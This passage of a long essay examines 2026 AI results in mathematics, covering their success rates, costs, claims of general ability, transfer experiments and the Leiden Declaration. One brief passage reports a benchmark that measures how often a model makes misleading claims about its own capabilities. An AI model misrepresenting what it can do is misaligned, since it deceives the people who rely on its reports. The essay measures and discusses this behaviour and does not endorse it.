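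According to the article, no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem, and the successes so far had come on relatively accessible problems. This claim is more careful than Newport's, because the article treats choosing a promising direction as a form of creativity and allows that AI might soon be able to build such theories.

Gowers came to a similar view in August, based on ten results OpenAI released. He writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that they included the first construction of a non-sofic group, roughly a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Another result concerned how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of one colour when the line between every pair of points gets one of k colours. The model showed that this number grows faster than any exponential in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his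 lifetime.

The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers accepted that language models could prove difficult theorems, but judged that their best proofs did not match their best disproofs. He listed eight ways to look for an example. Some, such as checking standard examples or picking an object at random, reward broad knowledge and many attempts. Others require what he called a "nose", a sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to drop it.

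He thought that the models lacked this sense, partly because of his experience with GPT-5.6 Pro. Its output often included claims to have reduced a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising "until it has happened five times" without progress. He suggested that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so training on them gives a model little information about how mathematicians decide what to abandon. He would accept that AI had cleared the hurdle when it found a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike any he had considered.

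### The results of the autumn

The deflationary argument is weaker against the results that followed. On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. Most of the rest are general arguments, and although some of those are also disproofs, a talent for finding counterexamples cannot account for the release as a whole.

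The most important results were not counterexamples. In one paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a thin, narrowing sliver of that region. The number theorist Frank Calegari called this an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. In another paper, the model showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

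Both papers partly support the claim that AI mainly recombines existing ideas. The paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers with certain prime factors, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. However, human mathematicians make many of their advances in the same way. Experts also cared about these problems and had not neglected them.

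Several other results from late August onwards test the explanation more directly:

| Result | Kind | Did experts neglect the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere (August) | Construction | Partly; an influential paper had ruled it out |
| Singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations (September) | Counterexample to permanent smoothness | No; a long research programme had pursued it |
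| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | Refutation | Largely; many results relied on the hypothesis |
| Local smoothing conjecture (October) | Positive proof | No |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Positive proof | No |

The result on the six-dimensional sphere fits Newport's argument fairly well. Mathematicians had wondered since 1947 whether the sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that a 1996 paper asserted that it does not. Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found such a structure. Philip Engel, a mathematician who rewrote their argument more clearly, said that "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer" without AI.

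The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even better example. It was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that people posted simpler proofs within days. As with the unit distance problem, experts had relied on a false belief, and they found the argument against it easier to improve than to discover.

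The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The open question was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes OpenAI's result as only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The answer is a counterexample, but mathematicians had already considered that possibility. Kakaes reports that the result followed a long research programme, which also led to a dispute over credit. Neglect by experts therefore doesn't explain the success, though persistence may explain much of it, since OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents.

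Neglected counterexamples do not explain how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture that limits how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which says roughly how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025, so specialists were already working hard to prove statements of this kind.

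The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case against the explanation. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had believed it, studied it and built careers around it for generations. In August, a research version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, but the attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). On 20 November, Alpöge announced a full proof, found with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof passed the Lean community's checks by the next day and also covers the generalized hypothesis.

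Gowers predicted in May that results would soon become hard to explain away. This one is hard to explain away because experts already held the right belief, had strong reasons to look for a proof, and had looked for more than a century. Persistence alone is unlikely to explain Claude's success, since a search without good judgement about what to try would have had almost no chance on a problem like this. Some of that judgement may have been Alpöge's. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed at earlier stages.

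It is harder to say whether the proof contains the kind of new theory that AI lacked in August. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was more than 250,000 pages long, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that this proof falls short because a proof should give people understanding.

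Their objection is about what readers gain from a proof, whereas Newport's was about what it took to find one, and a search can involve much insight even if its output is unreadable. But Gowers's cap-set test requires a mathematician to look at the method and be surprised by it, and nobody can do that until someone has extracted a method from the code. By the time OpenAI announced the unit distance result, nine mathematicians had already reduced the argument to a few pages.

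## How many attempts failed, and what did a success cost?

If a long search succeeds only when the searcher can tell which ideas to pursue, a success rate roughly measures that ability. In his May post, Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI could calculate the model's success rate, because "we have a numerator but not a denominator". The numerator was one solved problem. The denominator was the number of problems or attempts it took to get that success, and OpenAI had not said how many prompts it tried or how many failed. Marcus added that he had no data on what the model cost to run.

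The conjecture is false however many attempts the model needed to refute it, but the missing number of attempts does affect what people should expect when they give the model another problem.

### One success from ten problems or from a thousand

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved one open problem. The model tried each problem once, at a cost of $1,000 per attempt, and always produced something that looked like a proof. An automated grader accepted every correct proof and 1% of the false ones.

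| | One success in 10 problems | One success in 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| 95% confidence interval for the true rate | 0.3% to 45% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| Computing cost per success | $10,000 | $1 million |
| False proofs the grader accepts, on average | 0.09 | 10 |

If an attempt costs c and a fraction p of attempts succeed, a success costs c/p on average. Failures therefore raise the cost of a success, even when the successful run was cheap. A mathematician with a similar problem might pay $1,000 for a one-in-ten chance of a solution, but few would pay that for a one-in-a-thousand chance.

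The last row is about how much time experts must spend checking proofs. In the first case, a proof that the grader accepts is very probably correct. In the second, the grader accepts about 11 proofs and only one is right, so someone has to read them all or translate them into Lean. This extra work is a practical consequence of the false proofs Melanie Matchett Wood warned about.

One success is weak evidence even when the number of attempts is known. The confidence intervals for one success in ten attempts and one in a thousand overlap slightly, so a model with the first record could in principle be no better than a model with the second. The difficulty of the problems also matters, because solving one in ten would be a poor result on textbook exercises but an extraordinary one on famous conjectures.

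OpenAI presented the theorem as evidence of what its models can do, so anyone who might rely on such a model has reason to ask how often it works. That is true even though mathematicians don't publish their own failure rates either, and nobody thinks less of a theorem because its author failed to prove others.

### What OpenAI disclosed in May

OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems but did not say how many there were or how the model did on the rest of them. Erdős posed hundreds of problems, as Understanding AI notes, so the collection could have been anything from a handful to several hundred.

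Understanding AI estimates from OpenAI's graph of success against test-time compute that the success rate was about one half at the largest budget. At that rate, five independent runs would produce at least one proof 97% of the time. This partly answers Marcus's question, because it means OpenAI would not have needed many attempts at this problem if it had used the largest budget from the start. The tests came after the first proof, so the lucky timing of the original success should not inflate the rate. The announcement does not give a price for any of the budgets.

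However, OpenAI measured this success rate on a problem it chose because the model had already solved it. Suppose a model can solve only one of 500 problems, and that one only half the time. Its average success rate across the list is 1 in 1,000. If the company tried each problem once and the attempt at the solvable one worked, it could announce the result, rerun the model on that problem and draw a graph that reached 50%. A far better model, with an even chance on every one of the 500 problems, would produce the same graph.

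Fixing the list before anyone knows which problems the model can solve avoids this ambiguity. First Proof did this in February with its ten questions. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. For a second round, the organizers imposed stricter rules, which only OpenAI and three academic groups accepted. Scientific American reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven of the ten problems.

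That is a proper success rate, and a high one. But First Proof used questions that its contributors had already answered, so people could solve each one with existing mathematics. Open problems may not be solvable that way, so the success rate on them is likely to be lower.

### Ten results in August

At the start of August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and this time it included a cost. Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions "would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". Sol was a model that OpenAI already sold.

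Readers disagreed about what this meant. OpenAI's wording refers to the total number of tokens, which would make the average cost $200 per result, and thezvi read it that way. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took it to mean less than $2,000 for each result.

On either reading, the figure covers only the search for solutions to the problems that the model solved. It excludes the later work of preparing the manuscripts, which people and the model did together, and of translating the arguments into Lean, which the model did. It also uses Sol's prices, although Astra did the work. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, and he wanted to see the prompts.

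Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company "did try other major problems without success", including Millennium Prize Problems. He added that it had not spent much on each problem and could push test-time compute much further. So OpenAI tried more than ten problems, but Brown didn't say how many. If it tried 100 at the same price, each success cost ten times the advertised figure.

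Even with a poor success rate, the results would have been cheap by the standards of a year earlier. In March 2025, Tamay Besiroglu bet Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* for at most $100,000 each in computing. Litt gave him odds of three to one. At $2,000 a problem, 49 failures and one success would together cost $100,000. Litt conceded in August 2026, before any paper strictly met the terms, because he thought it was clear that one would.

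Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Fable, one of Anthropic's models, with a generic prompt and no internet access. He reported that it solved half of them within a day. Marcus responded that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group", meaning it had not checked whether existing models could do the same. thezvi agreed that OpenAI should at least have tried Sol with a similar budget.

The criticism is fair about Astra's advantage over other models. Without a comparison, nobody could tell whether the new model was much better or people just hadn't tried the older ones. But Fable's five out of ten is not a general success rate, and neither is the 50% on the May graph. Alpöge used a list from which OpenAI had already removed every problem that Astra failed to solve. People who tried the same problems without that filter did worse, at least sometimes. Henry Yuen, who had proved an earlier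 version of one of the ten results, had given the problem to GPT-5.5 a month before and got little progress. A general success rate would have to count his attempt too, but nobody collects such failures.

### About 4,000 problems in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the accompanying repository included statistics on how many problems the company had attempted. The next day, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) put that number at about 4,000, which implies a success rate of about 9%.

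That rate includes partial successes. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

The number of successes also changed slightly after publication. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of errors, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. These corrections hardly change the success rate. At the time, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

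A failure rate of more than 90% is less damning than it sounds, because these were open problems. Some of the solved problems also appear to be important. Leech and colleagues found that the release included solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that one AI-made ranking lists as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, its success rate on them was 18%, twice the rate for the whole release, and if it tried fewer, the rate was higher. An AI ranking is an imperfect guide to importance, but if the model had succeeded mainly on problems nobody cared about, one would expect its success rate on this list to be lower than its overall rate.

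#### The earlier rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have yielded about 1,800 successes. The company's 6 October announcement does not mention the 45% figure.

A stricter definition of success is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 372 already include special cases. The two rates more probably come from different lists of problems or different computing budgets. The success rate would be higher on problems that experts had picked as promising than on a broad sweep of open problems, and higher if the model had longer to think. OpenAI may also have held back some results in October. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing the problem list and computing budget behind the 45%. Without that information, the fall from 45% to 9% is not evidence that the model got worse or that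 the first figure was false.

#### Marcus's reply

The day after the release, Marcus (2026) repeated his complaint in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*: "We know nothing about the failure rate." He said he had written the post in extreme haste before a long flight, and he based it on a short extract in which OpenAI referred to its "same procedure" without describing it.

He was almost certainly wrong about the failure rate by then. OpenAI's announcement the day before had pointed readers to the statistics, and TechSpot published the figure of about 4,000 on the day of his post. He also asked whether the model had written its proofs in one attempt or several. Earlier that day, Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, had reported OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

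His other objections held up better. OpenAI had not explained how it trained the model, and Leech and colleagues found that it had published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. OpenAI called the summaries "reasoning traces", a name that Leech and colleagues reject because the summaries are heavily compressed. Outsiders cannot check whether the prompts for the other results contained hints. The October figures do not cover May, for which the size of the original collection of Erdős problems is still missing.

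#### The price of an October result

OpenAI said the average result took roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. As in August, the average covers only results and leaves out the problems on which the model failed.

The number of problems attempted lets us estimate how much the failures add to the cost. If a failed problem cost as much as a solved one, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per result if only full solutions count. These figures may be too low, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but may use its whole budget when it doesn't. But they would have to be too low by a large factor for a typical result to have cost as much as a mathematician's annual salary.

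The low average price does not apply to the best-known result in the release, the theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. OpenAI said that this theorem had not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

### Newport's forecasts

In the email that Marcus published in May, Cal Newport predicted that the new model would be "massively expensive to prompt", since many people assumed it was OpenAI's answer to Mythos, a very large model from Anthropic. He also thought AI mathematics would move towards "smaller, cheaper, math-tuned" language models with more powerful scaffolding.

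OpenAI gave no price for the May run, so nobody could test the first prediction directly. The earliest evidence against it was the disproof that Xiao Ma obtained from another model with a small hint. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* identifies that model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then available to everyone. The article suggests that the May result may be partly due to better elicitation, which can be as simple as asking a model the right question. If so, people could already buy much of the ability at an ordinary price, though the hint made Ma's run an easier test than OpenAI's.

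The August and October figures are stronger evidence against Newport, even after allowing for failures. But he would have been right about the Navier–Stokes problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) describes an 88-hour run with 10,000 AI agents, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for it. That one proof cost about as much as all 4,000 problems in the October release, by the rough estimate above. Anthropic's work on cryptography falls between the two, as Willison reports that the company spent $100,000 on tokens to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems.

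OpenAI used the same internal model for the Navier–Stokes proof and the October release. The cost of a result therefore depends much more on how many copies of the model people run, and for how long, than on the price of a prompt. This also weakens Newport's inference from the supposed expense that the May experiment "might be more about marketing" than about advancing mathematics. Mathematicians could use a method that costs a few thousand dollars per success, although a cheap result can still be good marketing.

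Newport's second prediction was reasonable in May, because most earlier successes had relied on scaffolding. Understanding AI gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve a piece of code step by step. In a test on 67 mathematical problems, it improved on the best published answers for some. But people had to turn each problem into something the system could optimize, then turn its output back into mathematics. It could do little with conceptual questions that have no quantity to improve.

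For the October release, by contrast, Dent reported one prompt to one agent, which is almost no scaffolding, and the model was a frontier model, meaning one of the company's most capable. Scaffolding did matter for the hardest problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system", and 10,000 agents cannot work on one problem without software to divide the work and collect the results. Newport was therefore partly right about scaffolding, but OpenAI used it with a frontier model instead of a small one tuned for mathematics.

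## Does success in mathematics show general ability?

OpenAI's choice of a general model over one tuned for mathematics is also the starting point of its case that the unit distance result matters outside the field. The announcement never sets this out as a formal argument, but OpenAI reasons roughly as follows:

1. The company did not build the model for mathematics or aim it at this problem.
2. A long proof works only if the reasoning holds together from beginning to end. The model therefore kept a complicated argument coherent, and it also connected distant fields and produced work that survived expert scrutiny.
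3. Those abilities are useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine.
4. The result is therefore evidence that such models can help with research in general, and in time automate more of it.

Few people would deny that coherent reasoning is useful in medicine, but OpenAI assumes without argument that a model that reasons coherently in a proof will also do so about a drug trial. Each step in a proof either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, whereas an argument about a drug also depends on measurements that may be wrong, so it can be coherent and still reach a false conclusion.

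The word "general-purpose" can describe how a company trained a model, which tasks the model can attempt, or how well it does them. OpenAI said the system was not trained specifically for mathematics, but a general system's training may still have included a great deal of mathematics. A large language model can attempt almost any question that someone can type, but the announcement gives no figures for performance outside mathematics. A reader could easily mistake a statement about training for one about performance.

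OpenAI's claims of generality grew stronger later in the year. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

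### The streetlight

In his email to Marcus, Newport compared OpenAI to the drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Newport thought the company's best results came from mathematics and coding because those few areas suit language models. He added that few markets are "smaller and less lucrative than professional academic mathematics". He argued that if the model were brilliant more generally, OpenAI would have shown it earning or saving large sums for the kinds of companies it wants as customers.

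Marcus complained that there was "exactly zero data" on how the model did on other benchmarks or whether it had stopped hallucinating (stating falsehoods with confidence). A correct proof could not have shown whether the model had stopped hallucinating. OpenAI graded the model's answer and had experts check it before publishing, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a legal deadline usually gets an unchecked answer.

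Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, and his co-authors also argued in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) that publicity about such results misleadingly turns particular mathematical tasks into measures of the general reasoning of commercial products. They wrote that the industry invests on the assumption "that capabilities developed through mathematical theorem proving will extend to broader general reasoning". In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Harris added that the industry had come to see theoretical mathematics as an essential step towards AGI.

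Some researchers hold this view openly. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) describes a "math for AI" vision, which proposes that learning to solve mathematical problems might improve language models' general reasoning, as research suggests it does for people. Companies also use mathematics to measure progress. In July 2026, OpenAI timed its proof of another old conjecture to coincide with the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* presents this as part of a heavy investment in pure mathematics as a benchmark of progress towards reasoning.

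Mathematics could be good for training general ability in a model but bad for measuring it. A model might learn habits from proofs that help it in every field, even if its mathematics score predicts little about its biology score.

### Why automatic checking matters

Newport didn't explain in detail why mathematics and coding suit these models, but much of the reason is how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a question, something scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method needs a great many scores, so it works best in fields where a computer can supply them, which are called verifiable domains.

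Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built training sets for six fields and had to score answers differently across them. In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. In coding, it ran the model's program on test cases. Many science answers can be worded in several ways, so a second language model judged whether the response agreed with the reference answer. The researchers kept 54,400 of about 162,000 mathematics problems but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, partly because they filtered the science questions more strictly to compensate for noisier data and a less reliable judge.

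Proofs are harder to score than final answers because a theorem can have many correct proofs. Lean solves this for proofs written as code. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* points out that developers can generate and check vast numbers of formal problems without human oversight, which gives them "an effectively unlimited source of feedback". Developers can also use proofs in ordinary prose for training. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) took exercises from mathematics textbooks and had a language model compare each attempted proof with the textbook's solution. They rewarded a proof only if all eight separate reviews found it correct.

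Treatment plans and business strategies are harder to score, because their outcomes may take months and depend on many other factors. Developers can instead train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, but people can like a response that is wrong.

The streetlight in Newport's comparison is automatic scoring, and companies have good reason to work on problems that can be scored this way. He would still be wrong about what the results mean if the reasoning that models learn on these problems also worked elsewhere, and researchers have tested whether it does.

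### Experiments on transfer

The cleanest test is to train a copy of a model on mathematics alone and compare it with the original on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first examined more than 20 open models and found that most of those that succeeded in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, based on whether its own final answers were right.

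Both copies became much better at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, the score rose from 13% to 52% with imitation and to 56% with reinforcement learning. On coding problems, the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved from 30% to 41%, while the copy trained by imitation fell to 22%. The reinforcement learning copy also kept its score of about 70% on following instructions, while the imitation copy's score fell to 42%. This result is the best experimental support for OpenAI's argument, because the company also trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning.

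A later experiment with the same starting model was less encouraging. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used 48,000 mathematics problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had published, and also trained a Google model, Gemma-3-12B, on them. Their scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
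| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (recognizing hallucinations) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

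The same training made Qwen better at science and planning but worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. The row on hallucination bears on Marcus's question. Huan and colleagues found that mathematical training raised Qwen's score on that test from 35.7% to 40.7%, but here the score fell by almost seven points, even though both groups started with the same model and took their problems from the same source.

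Cheng, Huang and colleagues think the mixed results come from a change in which strategies a model prefers. They compared 16 answers from Qwen before training with 16 after training on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their mathematical account, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that earn rewards and preserves the model's earlier preferences among them. On a new task, the trained model therefore chooses a strategy that works with probability π₀(S ∩ M)/π₀(S), where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities on that task, S is the set of strategies that training favours there, and M is the set that would work.

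Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and training favours A and B until C disappears. A then rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. The model finds tasks that need B easier, but can no longer do tasks that need C. Real training rarely eliminates a strategy completely, but the example shows how the same training can help with one task and hurt another.

#### Into mathematics and out of it

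Transfer also seems to work better into mathematics than out of it. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check its answers, and another on ordinary conversation, using a reward model to score its replies without any correct answers to compare them with. On MATH500, a standard mathematics test, the first copy's score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% and the second's to 79.2%.

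The copy trained on mathematics improved from 58.5% to 82.9% on a coding test, but its score on graduate-level science stayed at 43.4%. In conversation, its win rate against a reference model rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, less than half the 61.2% reached by the copy trained on conversation. The conversational copy, by contrast, improved at mathematics nearly as much as the mathematical copy did.

The difference was larger still in logic and puzzles. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on mathematics raised their model's score on a logic test by 9 points, while training on logic raised it by 77. On puzzles, mathematical training added 4 points and puzzle training added 27. Every kind of training raised the model's MATH500 score by at least 18 points, but much of that gain may come from learning to present answers properly. Before this training, the model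 scored around 40% on MATH500, whereas Yin and colleagues measured the same model at 71.6%.

The 2025 experiment by Cheng, Hao and colleagues fits this pattern. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained in other fields, but improved meaningfully at logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables only when trained on those tasks. The researchers suggest that the text models first learn from contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training brings out those abilities.

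If they are right, OpenAI's inference is weaker, because skill in mathematics is one of the easier abilities to get from general training. Success in mathematics is then weak evidence about which other abilities the same training produced.

None of these experiments involved long proofs, but the study by Kong and colleagues comes closer. Their model learned to look things up in a textbook while working on a proof, and its overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5%. The improvement carried over very well to probability and statistics, which the researchers had left out of the training, with accuracy rising from 56.8% to 86.7%. It carried over only slightly outside mathematics, where the model gained 1.7 and 2.3 points on two tests of handling long material.

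All these models are small compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and most of the experiments trained them on one field for a short time. The experiments show that transfer isn't automatic, but they don't measure how much of it took place in a far larger model with much more varied training. The performance of OpenAI's own models on other work is better evidence of that.

### OpenAI's models outside mathematics

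In May there was nothing to go on, as Marcus said. By September there was a good deal, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of tests. Astra, the model behind the August results, is not necessarily the one behind the May proof. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0 | 97.6 |
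| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploiting recent software flaws | 5.5 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work at the command line | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9 | 60.3 |

Biology and medicine were two of the fields OpenAI had named in May, and the gains there are small. Astra failed on 2.4% of the mathematics test, down from 17% for its predecessor, Sol. In the life sciences, Astra's shortfall was 39.7%, compared with 40.1% for Sol. Different tests have different scales, and a flaw in a test can hold down every model's score. Even so, Astra came close to a full score on a very hard mathematics test but was barely better than Sol at biology, as the critics would have expected.

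They would not have expected some of the other results in the comparison. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on professional tasks and was seven times as successful at exploiting recent software flaws. OpenAI built that security test from flaws of the previous three months so that the model could not have learned about them in training, and Astra also found two unknown flaws during the test. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol under 20%. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 run but says they were not specific to that test. ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence in the comparison for some general ability, because remembered facts are of little use in an unfamiliar environment.

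These gains may not have transferred from mathematics. OpenAI credits the improvement in professional work to "targeted training for professional environments" and better use of computers, which suggests separate progress. It gives no comparable explanation for the security results. But an attack on a program either works or fails, so a computer can score it, as it can score a puzzle with a definite goal. The evidence fits a wider version of Newport's argument, that models improve fastest on tasks a computer can score, which include much more than mathematics and ordinary coding.

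OpenAI's October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, includes a result in physics, another field on OpenAI's list. The result concerns the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. This goes beyond pure mathematics, but into the part of physics that most resembles it, where the work consists of proofs and calculations and needs no experiment.

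Marcus got only a partial answer on hallucination. Astra's rate on an internal OpenAI benchmark was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol. OpenAI says this benchmark tests for misleading claims a model makes about its own capabilities, such as saying it can do something it can't. It doesn't measure how often Astra gets facts about the world wrong.

To prove that training in mathematics improves Astra's work in other fields, OpenAI would have to train a second Astra without the mathematics and compare the two, which would be extremely expensive. Hospitals and laboratories only need to know how well the model does the work they need, and a score in medicinal chemistry is more useful for that than any theorem.

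### Newport's commercial test

The lack of a business case in OpenAI's May announcement is only weak evidence that the model had no business use. Newport's point about customers assumes that OpenAI would lead with its most profitable example if it had one. But a company may prefer to show a proof because outsiders can check it, while a customer's savings are usually private and hard to trace to one piece of software. OpenAI gave checkability as a reason for using mathematics as a testbed.

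The September release included the kind of example he had asked for, but not the figures for revenue or savings. OpenAI selected the customers it quoted, with the trading firm Jane Street commenting on Astra's coding and "trading intuition", and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, on how Astra handles complex legal tasks.

The finances of AI companies are a rougher test of general ability. In the same May post, Marcus noted that Anthropic was projecting its first quarterly profit, of $559 million. He added that a one-off discount on computing might exceed the entire profit, and that it was unclear whether later quarters would be profitable. Even so, a company with such large computing bills could not come close to breaking even by selling only to academic mathematicians, so its models must have paying customers elsewhere.

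The fact that customers pay for AI doesn't fully meet Newport's test, which was about money that customers make or save. A customer may pay because AI already saves it money or because it hopes AI will. Total revenue also doesn't show how general the models are. Newport had placed coding under the streetlight alongside mathematics, and the market for coding is very large, so an AI company could earn billions there with models that aren't much good at anything else. Settling these questions would require revenue broken down by type of work and evidence of what customers gained from each.

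## The Leiden Declaration and its advice to governments

The best-known advice mathematicians gave governments about AI in 2026 is "Don't believe the hype", the heading of a two-sentence recommendation in the Leiden Declaration, which has 23 recommendations in all. Sixteen researchers began work on the Declaration in autumn 2025, months before OpenAI's announcement of 20 May, though the headlines could make it look like an open letter in reply. It mentions neither OpenAI nor the unit distance conjecture.

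### Eight months of drafting

The idea for the Leiden Declaration came up in a pub in Cambridge, according to *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame were in town for a conference and decided to hold a workshop in Leiden to start on a document with colleagues. About 60 people from ten countries attended in September 2025. Most were academics, including historians and philosophers as well as mathematicians, and some had worked in industry or government.

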